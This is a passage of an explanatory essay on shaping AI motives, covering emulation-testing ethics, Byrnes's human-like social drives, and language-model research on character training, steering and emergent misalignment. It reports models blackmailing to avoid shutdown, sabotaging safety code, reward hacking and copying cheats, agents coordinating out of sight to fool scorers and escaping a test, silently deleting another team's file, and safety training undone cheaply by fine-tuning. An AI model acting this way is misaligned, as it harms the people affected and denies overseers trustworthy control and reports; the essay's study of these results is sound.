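- creating her for its own purposes
- destroying copies of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her any political voice

Several of these are the safety measures themselves. For example, a test of how Emma would behave if she were free works only if she wrongly believes she is free.

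Emma goes through about 10 million years of experience in one stage of testing before the company lets customers use her. The sample-size formula gives a similar figure. Testing 1,000 teaching methods on 780 copies each, and following every copy for ten years, would take 7.8 million years. Some of those methods would do harm, as Scared Straight did, and each harmful one would affect hundreds of copies before the developers noticed.

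The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she would not have existed without the tests. Bradley and Saad answer that a benefit doesn't generally cancel a wrong. Helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't excuse stealing $1,000 from her. The final Emma's pleasant life also doesn't benefit the earlier versions the company deleted. The company might instead say that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasoned like that, they would create the race they feared.

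Consent looks more promising for uploads than for Emma, who began as an incoherent mixture of other people's brains. A particular person could agree to the experiments before being scanned. Shulman thinks suitable volunteers exist, because some people would regard deleting a recent copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes agree to take part without knowing exactly how the researchers will deceive them.

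But those volunteers can usually leave. A copy who changed her mind halfway through a distressing test could leave only if the developers let her, and each time they did, they would lose data about how she behaves under pressure. Bradley and Saad also point out that a person who agrees at one time may not agree later, especially if the experiment changes what she wants. The developers could edit a copy so that she was happy to continue, but then her agreement would be a result of the experiment and could not justify it.

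Cruel treatment could also make emulations more dangerous. Even Wyeth, who expects most emulations to care about their originals, thinks one might scheme against an original who forced it to work constantly for no reward. An emulation who discovered that her developers had deceived and deleted thousands of her copies would have good reason to stop cooperating with them. The developers could erase the discovery from her memory, but she or any other copy might make it again.

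## AI built with human-like social drives

A developer who copies a person's brain also copies that person's motives, even if nobody understands them, but the designers of a brain-like AI would have to decide what it finds rewarding. A bad choice could produce an AI as clever as a person but with no concern for people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at Astera, has spent years trying to work out what makes human brains capable of kindness, so that designers could build something similar.

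### How drives and learning produce motives

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems, which Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem picks up concepts, skills and habits from experience. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and sends the reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains how an inborn drive produces a learned desire. A drive is a circuit that responds to something specific, such as food when a mouse is hungry, by sending a reward signal inside the brain. The brain then credits whatever the mouse had in mind just before the reward, so a cupboard that holds cheese starts to seem attractive. This learned attraction is a desire, and it lasts only while the cupboard keeps predicting rewards. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse loses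 interest in the cupboard. Similarly, a brain-like AI that learned kindness from its trainers' rewards could unlearn it when those rewards stopped, unless one of its own drives kept rewarding kindness.

Human drives also respond to thoughts. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, people could end the bad feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain learns which thoughts resemble the sight of a spider and responds to them with the same unpleasant signal. This would explain why people feel bad about a friend's illness even when the friend is abroad. A caring AI would need a similar mechanism, or it would care only about people it could see.

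### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes thinks a single inborn circuit produces much of human social behaviour. Its effect depends on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval: it feels good when they like or admire us |
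| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good | Provocation: it feels good to pick a fight |

Sympathy makes people want their friends to be happy. The desire for approval makes them follow norms and seek status, and eventually take pride in being a certain sort of person. People can even care how someone absent or fictional would judge them, such as Jesus or a cartoon hero.

This theory is still speculative. In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the groups of neurons that are supposed to separate friends from enemies. He is also still revising the theory, and a developer who had followed his earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, would have built the wrong drives. In June 2026 he added a notice to that essay advising people not to bother reading it.

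### How the drives can fail

A friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, which gives people a reason to help but also a reason to stop noticing it. Byrnes lists several ways to stop noticing. People can look away, or see the sufferer as less than a person, for example by attending to his deformities instead of his face. They can also come to see him as an enemy, decide he is unimportant, or persuade themselves he is fine. All of these help explain how slave owners could tolerate the suffering they saw.

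Increasing sympathy would not necessarily solve this. In Byrnes's analogy, someone in a park may pick up a single piece of litter, but if there is a skip's worth, she will go and sit somewhere else. This is close to Singer's account of empathic distress. Sympathy can also attach to the wrong things. An AI that worried about the welfare of teddy bears might spend resources on them that people needed.

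Even well-aimed sympathy could be dangerous in a powerful AI. An AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that the approval drive stops most people from wanting anything like this, because it leads them to respect what others want. Sympathy would therefore have to be strong enough to matter but too weak to override everything else, and he doesn't know what the right strength is.

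A desire for approval can also be dangerous. An AI that wanted people to admire it could brainwash them. Or it might behave well only because it feared exposure, and a sufficiently clever AI could think of lies that nobody would detect. Byrnes worries about this partly because, when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. But he also notices that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, while he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them. He concludes that he mainly cares about his pride in being honest, and that such pride can last even when one party is far more powerful than the other, though only under the right conditions.

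One man's introspection is weak evidence, but experiments support both sides of his argument. People who rolled dice in private gave up most of what they could have gained by lying, so fear of exposure can't be their only reason for honesty. But the stakes in the dice experiments were small, and leaders in the Swiss experiment on power became more selfish when they had more to gain. Neither result shows how someone would behave if nobody could ever punish or even criticise them.

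### Raising an AI in a loving family

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, explained why it would not be enough to raise an AI in a loving home, an idea people often suggest when they first hear about the problem. Children respond to kindness by becoming kind because their brains are built to, and an AI would do the same only if its designers had built in that response. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still want only paperclips after a happy childhood. Yudkowsky added that it would be easier to make an AI that was kind regardless of how people treated it.

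Yudkowsky's main point is hard to dispute, and the chimpanzees that grew up in human homes illustrate it. His claim that unconditional kindness would be easier to produce than human kindness is less convincing. He imagined programmers writing the AI's reactions line by line, but a brain-like AI would learn most of its behaviour. If its designers can choose only its rewards and experiences, they may find unconditional kindness no easier to produce.

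Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and adds that the effects of upbringing may not last. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but after moving out, adults often settle into whatever suits them. This fits twin studies, which find that the shared environment has a small effect. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after it left its developers. Byrnes therefore starts by assuming that its behaviour would eventually depend on its drives and the world it lived in, and hardly at all on its upbringing.

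He allows for exceptions, noting that people from very different cultures have different ideas of a good life and that severe neglect did lasting damage to some Romanian orphans. An AI might also do something irreversible before the wider world had changed the AI's early motives, or rewrite its own code to make them permanent. In either case, its upbringing could matter more than a human's does.

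In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues proposed giving an AI human-like drives and then raising it among people. They suggested that drives towards social contact might be essential to its intelligence as well as its kindness. Jilk (2022), in *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, again recommended rearing an AI much like a child, because he thought no formula for its rewards could capture everything that matters to people. One of his co-authors on the 2017 paper has since lost confidence in the approach and now thinks that an AI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are so hard to copy, and that even humans are not reliably good outside the society that surrounds them.

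Byrnes thinks raising an AI in a family would probably work if the AI had the right drives, but he doubts it would be practical. Computer chips work about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if an AI used its hardware 10,000 times less efficiently than a brain does, it would run 1,000 times faster than a person, and 20 years of experience would take it about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of conversation with people, that would take seven months without a break. Several copies could talk to different people at once, but a company that skipped this step would still have a large advantage.

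Byrnes has suggested that an AI could do much of its social learning from videos, which it could watch at high speed. Developers could label the people it should admire, which would give them more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire. In his 2026 notes, he writes that videos could engage sympathy but not approval, which needs live people who react to what the AI does.

### Is human kindness evidence that alignment can work?

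In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that alignment researchers were neglecting their best evidence. Humans are the only general intelligences available to study, and many of them care about others, including children and animals with far less power. Some process in the brain must produce that concern, and Turner and Pope wanted researchers to find out how it works before deciding that it couldn't work in a machine. *Position Paper* (2025) likewise argues that people should base their expectations of advanced AI much more on what is known about animals and humans.

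Pope found it encouraging that people vary so widely in how much they care about others. Choosing the most caring of 1,000 people takes only about ten bits of selection, since halving the group ten times leaves one person. If so little selection makes such a difference, Pope argued, there should be room to go much further. Aeroplanes similarly lift far more than any bird can, using the same aerodynamic principles.

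However, those ten bits are useful only if somebody can tell who the best person is, and existing tests of character can't identify that person reliably. Developers choosing between AIs would have the same difficulty, and an AI might be better than a job applicant at working out what the developers wanted to see.

Critics replied that human kindness may depend on people having roughly equal power. A strong person could fall seriously ill tomorrow, so she has a selfish reason to support rules that protect the weak. An AI that never expected to be weak would lack this reason. Defenders of the approach pointed to loving parents and to vegans, who care about creatures that can do little for them in return. These examples show that such concern is possible, but designers would also need to know why many people don't feel it.

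Another critic pointed out that people find ways to get a reward without the result that used to come with it. Contraception, for example, lets them enjoy sex without having children. An AI that found human happiness rewarding might similarly learn to satisfy its drive with something that only resembled happiness.

*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (Berg, 2022) proposes using mathematical models from neuroscience to identify the processes behind prosocial behaviour, then building refined versions of those processes into AI. Berg points out that many safety plans already depend on these processes. For example, one plan has two AIs debate and a human decide which is right, so it depends on the judge not being a psychopath.

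Berg responds to the worry that human values might become dangerous in a far more intelligent mind by arguing that intelligence has no meaningful correlation with prosocial behaviour among people. But even the most intelligent person is far less capable than the AI that worries people. Intelligence is also not the same as power, and one commenter cited the saying that power corrupts. Another thought that Berg underrated the decades people spend caring for one another, negotiating and being judged. Berg answered that small children and even chimpanzees help others without that experience, but being a trustworthy judge of a superintelligent AI requires much more than helping someone in difficulty.

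Some of what makes people behave well may also lie outside their brains. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others. If societies do this partly through laws and reputation, an AI with perfectly copied human drives would still need a substitute for those outside influences.

### Changing the drives

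Therapists and parents have to work with the drives people already have, and existing drugs alter those drives only crudely. Designers of a brain-like AI could edit its reward signal directly. If Byrnes's model is right, they could set the AI to see everyone as a friend, which would remove schadenfreude and provocation. Genes seem to explain far more of the differences between adults than ordinary differences in upbringing do, so changing the inborn part of an AI might achieve much more than any training has achieved with people.

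The hostile drives may be hard to remove without side effects, though. Byrnes thinks an AI without spite could still stop a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But in his theory, people understand others partly by briefly feeling what they feel, so an AI that could not feel spite might misread people who do. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. Berg suspects that many prosocial motives have an unpleasant side, and that an AI able to love its neighbour might also be able to hate the neighbour's killer.

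Hostility may also help to maintain norms. When a reader asked how approval alone could lead people to punish rule-breakers, Byrnes suggested that punishment starts with ordinary conflicts. If Beth wants sushi and her sister Alice wants pizza, Alice may start to see Beth as an enemy and get angry. People learn from these conflicts that anger shows what a person values, so they later show anger at rule-breakers to impress those who value the rule. An AI without the hostile drives might follow rules itself but be slower to object when another AI broke them.

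Such changes would also take the AI outside the human range, making evidence about people a less reliable guide to it. Byrnes notes that this evidence would apply directly to an AI that resembled people in every respect. But the AI would not grow up in a human body, it might have ten times as many neurons, and its designers would probably have copied only some of the human drives. They would then need a detailed theory of how each drive combines with experience, which nobody has. The results of the ReSource trial of compassion training, for example, don't show how similar training would affect a mind with double the sympathy and no spite.

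*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, as long as it behaves safely whenever it actually has a chance to do something dangerous. It acknowledges that this does not solve the problem of AIs that only pretend to have good motives. Developers would also have to foresee which dangerous things the AI would have a chance to do. They could train many versions with different drives and compare them, which nobody could do with children. But Byrnes doubts that testing and inspecting the AI would be enough without a theory.

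### Byrnes's plan in 2026

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines that somebody has built a powerful brain-like AI that pursues its rewards ruthlessly, and that other groups will do the same within two years. His favourite plan is to give such an AI the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

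The plan depends on making the AI proud of being honest. Byrnes illustrates two ways of acquiring such pride with a man who becomes a wine connoisseur. The man may take up wine because his friends admire connoisseurs, or he may love the taste, come to admire others who share his passion, and grow proud of his own expertise. An AI that learned honesty to win admiration might learn only to seem honest, because people approve of that just as much. Byrnes would therefore give the AI a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hope that these grew into pride in finding the truth and sharing it.

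Byrnes thinks this mechanism made him as scrupulous as he is, but it clearly doesn't have that effect on everyone who likes finding things out. Somebody tampered with the data in a famous study of honesty, for example. Byrnes also calls the mechanism convoluted and is unsure how part of it works. Even if it worked, people might not believe the AI's warnings.

Byrnes hasn't solved how to keep the AI's values stable either. If developers keep correcting its sense of what is honest or good, it will eventually meet situations, such as those created by new technology, in which the corrections no longer match what the developers intended. If they stop correcting it, its understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes leans towards continuing the corrections and relying on the AI's foresight to protect the values it cares about, since people's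 values also keep changing as they learn.

Byrnes next plans to find out how differences in the strength of inborn drives give adults such different characters. Some people become sincerely truthful, while others say whatever will please their listeners. He thinks designers need to know why before they can choose the right drives for an AI.

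## Language models trained on human text

Researchers experiment on language models every day, which nobody can yet do with a human emulation or an AI with Byrnes's social drives. They can train a model by one method, ask it thousands of questions, then return to the original model and try another method. Several of these methods resemble ones people have tried on one another, such as giving reasons, telling stories with a moral and encouraging self-reflection. Some of them change models' behaviour a great deal, and some of their failures also resemble those seen in people.

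### Many characters and one assistant

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, because it needs some idea of how kidnappers write to continue a ransom note, and of what nurses notice to continue a nurse's diary. According to Marks and colleagues, later training mostly selects one of these characters, the assistant.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to stop him from shutting them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that safety training had not prepared Claude for such a situation, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in stories often do. In a related test, the same model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Later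 models still gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, so the assistant's character does not explain everything the model does.

### Training a character

Companies that train their models' characters publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed a public version of this training and tried it on three small models. They invented 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful-looking advice, and described each in about ten first-person statements. A larger model played the character, and the small models were trained to favor its answers over their own. Each small model then wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia entry on its beliefs and values, held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on these texts and conversations.

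The last step, self-reflection, is a little like NEPI's attempt to change how the Liberian men saw themselves, and here it seems to have worked. In one test, the original model answered a question and the retrained model had to continue. A program then guessed which character was speaking. For one of the models, it scored 0.95 out of 1 after the full training and 0.79 after training without self-reflection. The retrained models also mostly stayed in character when told to drop any role-play, while models that had only been told to play a character often went back to sounding like a standard assistant.

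Training changed traits that the statements did not mention. The researchers let the models choose between two traits at a time, from a set of about 150 that included "supportive" and "pedantic". The average correlation between the three models' preferences rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character.

However, most of these tests measured manner. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of one model all declined, each in its own voice. A model can sound caring without behaving better, just as a medical student can after an empathy course. The model that judged which trait an answer showed had also played the characters during training, so it was judging models it had helped to train. The method can also produce bad characters. The saboteur gave more wrong answers to factual questions than the original model, as its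 statements encouraged it to.

### Examples and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct more directly by putting Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of text. The table gives the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

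| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour did surprisingly little by itself, but it worked far better when the AI in the examples explained why it was refusing. The most efficient training used examples in which the AI faced no temptation. In these, a user asked for advice about, say, getting round a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's description of its character,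 misconduct was 19%.

Moral reasons seem to change people's behavior much less than they change models' behavior. A discussion class cut students' meat-eating by a few percentage points, and ethics professors behave about as well as their colleagues. One possible explanation is that a model produces both its reasons and its actions as text, often one after the other, so a better argument leads directly to a better act, whereas an ethicist can finish a chapter on animal suffering and still eat meat afterwards.

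Training a model on situations that closely resemble the test can also hide a problem without solving it. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the broader methods. School programmes have the same problem when pupils learn the lessons but don't apply them in the playground.

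Anthropic also designed the training, ran it and graded the results. In trials with people, effects tend to be larger when one group does all three. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

### Reading about good behaviour

If models learn how AIs behave from what people write about AIs, years of articles and films about treacherous machines could be making models behave worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training several versions of a fairly small model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which described badly behaved AIs for one version and well-behaved AIs for the other.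 The researchers then gave each version dilemmas and asked it to choose between a safe action and a harmful one.

| What the model read | Harmful choices, dilemmas covered by the invented documents | Harmful choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

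Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples the AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it, while a model that has read almost nothing about AI has never encountered that temptation. Surprisingly, after all the versions had gone through the same assistant training, the model that had read about bad AIs chose harmful actions less often than the model that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that later training may correct a fault more easily if the model has already seen many examples of it.

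Models this small can't do much more than choose between two written options, which is very different from resisting a temptation in the middle of a job. But Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in a larger model. Documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

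In about 12,000 of their stories, an AI used skills similar to those taught in cognitive behavioral therapy. It set healthy boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation, and the narrator described its thoughts. Adding these stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This could mean that psychological skills help a model as they help people, or that any story about a kind AI would have worked as well. The researchers say they don't know which.

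### Turning a trait up or down

Researchers can also change a model's character without teaching it anything. A model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers, called activations. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues had models answer questions while showing a trait, such as malice or flattery, and then without showing it. They calculated

direction = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

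The result is called a persona vector. Adding a multiple of it while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Chen and colleagues' method is the closest thing so far to the digital drugs that Bostrom proposed for emulations. It required only a short description of each trait, which slightly weakens Grace's objection that such drugs would require a thorough understanding of values. But making a model less malicious is a much cruder aim than giving it exactly the right goal.

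Persona vectors have side effects. Applying them strongly lowered models' scores on general knowledge tests. When Maiya and colleagues used a similar method to make a model sarcastic, the model answered a question about vaccines with a barely coherent rant in capital letters. A judging model rated their trained characters more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

Chen and colleagues had more success using the vectors preventively. They added the malicious direction while training a model on bad examples, so that the model could match the examples without becoming more malicious. When they then removed the direction, much less of the malice remained.

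### How misconduct spreads

A small amount of training on bad examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote flawed code, as expected, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to programming. On eight questions that the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, while the original model gave none.

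Training on the same code did almost no damage when the users in the examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class. This fits Marks and colleagues' account, since writing flawed code for a class doesn't suggest malice the way secretly giving people unsafe code does.

Two teams, led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers, turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. During training, they instruct the model to misbehave in the way the training examples show. The model is then less likely to learn misbehavior as part of its character, and it behaves better once the instruction is removed.

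Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the problem can also arise in ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where it could cheat in those ways. Once the model learned to get high scores without doing the tasks properly, which is called reward hacking, it also started to misbehave in other ways. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model in a single line that cheating was acceptable in these tasks reduced the other misbehavior by 75% to 90%, though the model cheated as much as before.

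In people, one kind of misconduct seems less likely to lead to other kinds than it does in models. Young offenders in Florida seemed mostly to encourage one another in the types of crime they had already committed. The difference may be that people have years of other experience and families who expect them to behave consistently, while a model's character may depend more heavily on its most recent training.

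Models can pick up cheating from one another without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. The agents came from six leading models and could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. In a later task with an empty record, 70% of those agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

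Dishion's delinquent boys encouraged each other by laughing, but most of the agents copied a cheat without encouragement, even when it was labelled as rejected in the record. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to do it, and may infer that cheating is normal on its team. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an incident in July involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately. They used an unapproved bulletin board to exchange more than 70,000 messages about how to fool the program scoring them. Some of them escaped from the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

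### Good conduct that does not travel

Safety training may work only in the setting where it took place, just as parent training sometimes improves a child's behaviour only at home. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model the usual safety training, based on conversations with users. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This may be worse than no improvement, because a developer who tested the model only in conversation would think the problem was solved.

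Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to a similar gap. Anthropic did nearly all of Claude 4's safety training in chat, without the tools that agents use to read files or send emails. That had been enough when people mainly used Claude to chat. The researchers later added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the training conversations. Although the tools were no use for the tasks, the model's behaviour as an agent improved faster. Varied practice seems to help, and it is much easier to arrange for a model than for a child.

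But the advice training did carry over from conversations to agents, so the setting cannot be the whole explanation. No theory yet predicts which lessons will carry over.

### Retraining and fade-out

When developers stop training a model, its character stops changing. Each conversation starts from the same point, as it would for an emulation reset every morning. Byrnes's concern that learned kindness could fade when its rewards stop therefore doesn't apply to a model that has stopped learning. But developers keep training models to add new skills, and customers train them for their own purposes. Either kind of training can undo what a model learned before.

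In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of one of OpenAI's models by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Even harmless examples weakened the safety training somewhat. Jiaming Ji and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of good examples and then on bad ones. The models that had seen the most good examples lost their good behaviour fastest at first, but the decline slowed as they approached how they had behaved when they had only learned to predict text. The researchers compare this to a spring, which pulls back harder the further it is stretched.

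Their explanation is that the first stage uses far more text than any later stage. In their simplified theory, if the first stage used 1,000 times as much text as the safety training, further training would disturb the effects of the safety training about 1,000 times as much as those of the first stage.

Larger gains also shrink more in programmes for children, but often because other children catch up. A model's gains shrink because its own conduct gets worse, much like that of a released prisoner who goes back to his old neighbourhood and habits. Unlike a probation officer, a developer can test the model after each round of training, repeat the safety training, or go back to a saved copy.

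Some improvements have survived further training. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on text about good AIs made harmful choices 9% of the time before its assistant training and 13% afterwards. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made harmful choices 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their documents and stories also lasted when they trained the model further by rewarding good behaviour. Unlike Qi's team, neither team deliberately tried to undo the gains.

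Tice and colleagues got almost the same result when they added the good documents only in the last 1% of the first stage of training. After assistant training, that model made harmful choices 15% of the time. There was therefore little sign that an early period of the first stage mattered most, unlike in human childhood, when severe early neglect can do lasting damage.

### How often current models cheat

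The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the 20 models it covers, including some whose results come from Faisal's report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
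| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't tell anyone. The estimates are rough (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated less than those companies' earlier models. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so the lowest rates may be underestimates.

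Other tests give much higher rates. Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the scope of its task or breaks the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when asked afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the detection program misses some cheating.

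*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Without a warning, they cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by looking up the solution online. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Honesty oaths for people also work best when they name the specific behaviour. But four of the models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the computers that ran the test.

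These rates cannot be compared with the effects of programmes for people. The finding that about half of the participants in dice experiments lie does not show that Grok 4.7 is about as honest as a person, because no one has given people Grok's tasks or given Grok the same reasons to lie. Trials with offenders measure how many people commit at least one offence over months or years, whereas the tracker measures how often one model cheats when a task invites it to. If each such task carries an independent 0.8% risk, even GPT-6.2 Astra has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them.

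Converting the results into standard deviations doesn't make them comparable with results from people. Using the formula for odds ratios, the fall from 45% to 9% in the study by Tice and colleagues is about 1.2 SD, several times the effect of therapy in Liberia. But a standard deviation in Liberia measures how much men differ from one another, whereas Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each main set of text and asked it the same questions in eight formats. Their margins of error therefore show how much the wording mattered, not how much a second model might differ after the same training.

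### Does it help that models resemble people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that current methods will give AIs a mix of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training. They think a superintelligent AI that pursued those drives would create a world containing nothing that people value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts that AIs' motives may well be strange but denies that disaster follows.

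How accurate an AI's motives need to be depends on what they are for. If an AI is going to reshape the world as fully as it can to suit its goals, those goals need to be almost exactly right. But developers mainly want an AI that follows instructions and won't do certain things, such as deceive its users or resist shutdown. Carlsmith compares the difference to two tasks for image software. The software recognises cats in nearly all ordinary photographs, though it makes some mistakes that no person would make, which suggests that the way it represents cats is odd. Using it to create the most catlike image possible would be a much harder test of that representation.

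Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every case its developers have tested but differs in some others. It could still tell the truth whenever a lie would be dangerous. Two honest people might also disagree about far-fetched cases, and we can still trust both with our money. On this argument, an AI doesn't have to be like people to be safe, but the likeness makes its behaviour easier to predict. People can guess how an honest person will act in a new situation, but have much less idea what schmonesty will require.

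Carlsmith admits that refusals can fail even when an AI understands them as a human would. An AI that pursues a goal strongly may find a route that its rules don't mention. The models that moved from web searches to probing the test computers did something like this. An AI will also override a rule that has too little weight when enough is at stake, while a rule with too much weight could make the AI useless for ordinary work.

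He also thinks language models may be less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A language model learns the concepts of honesty and harm from human text before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so the later training can use them. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genes, so evolution could not make them want to spread their genes. He says people who treat a chatbot's threats as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many chatbots that have behaved well. So far, most of the bad behaviour has had motives that people can recognise, such as finishing the task or staying switched on.

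But in his essay, calling a motive "human-like" only means that it uses human concepts. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would qualify, as long as it meant what we mean by paperclips. Methods for improving people require a closer likeness, because they depend on the model responding to reasons, stories and company roughly as a person would.

The experiments suggest that models to some extent treat honesty, kindness and respect for rules as parts of one character, so training on one can change the others, for better or worse. Training a model to give strangers good advice can make it less likely to blackmail anyone. Training it on a few thousand pieces of bad code can make it talk like a villain, whereas a less human-like mind might have learned only to write bad code.

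Carlsmith hopes that if future AIs follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots, most of them can help deal with the few that go wrong. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are more intelligent than people and have motives nobody understands, and he wants researchers to find an alternative quickly. Vaid's results are another reason for caution, because agents dealing with a cheating agent will have to look at what it did, and most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even after seeing it rejected.
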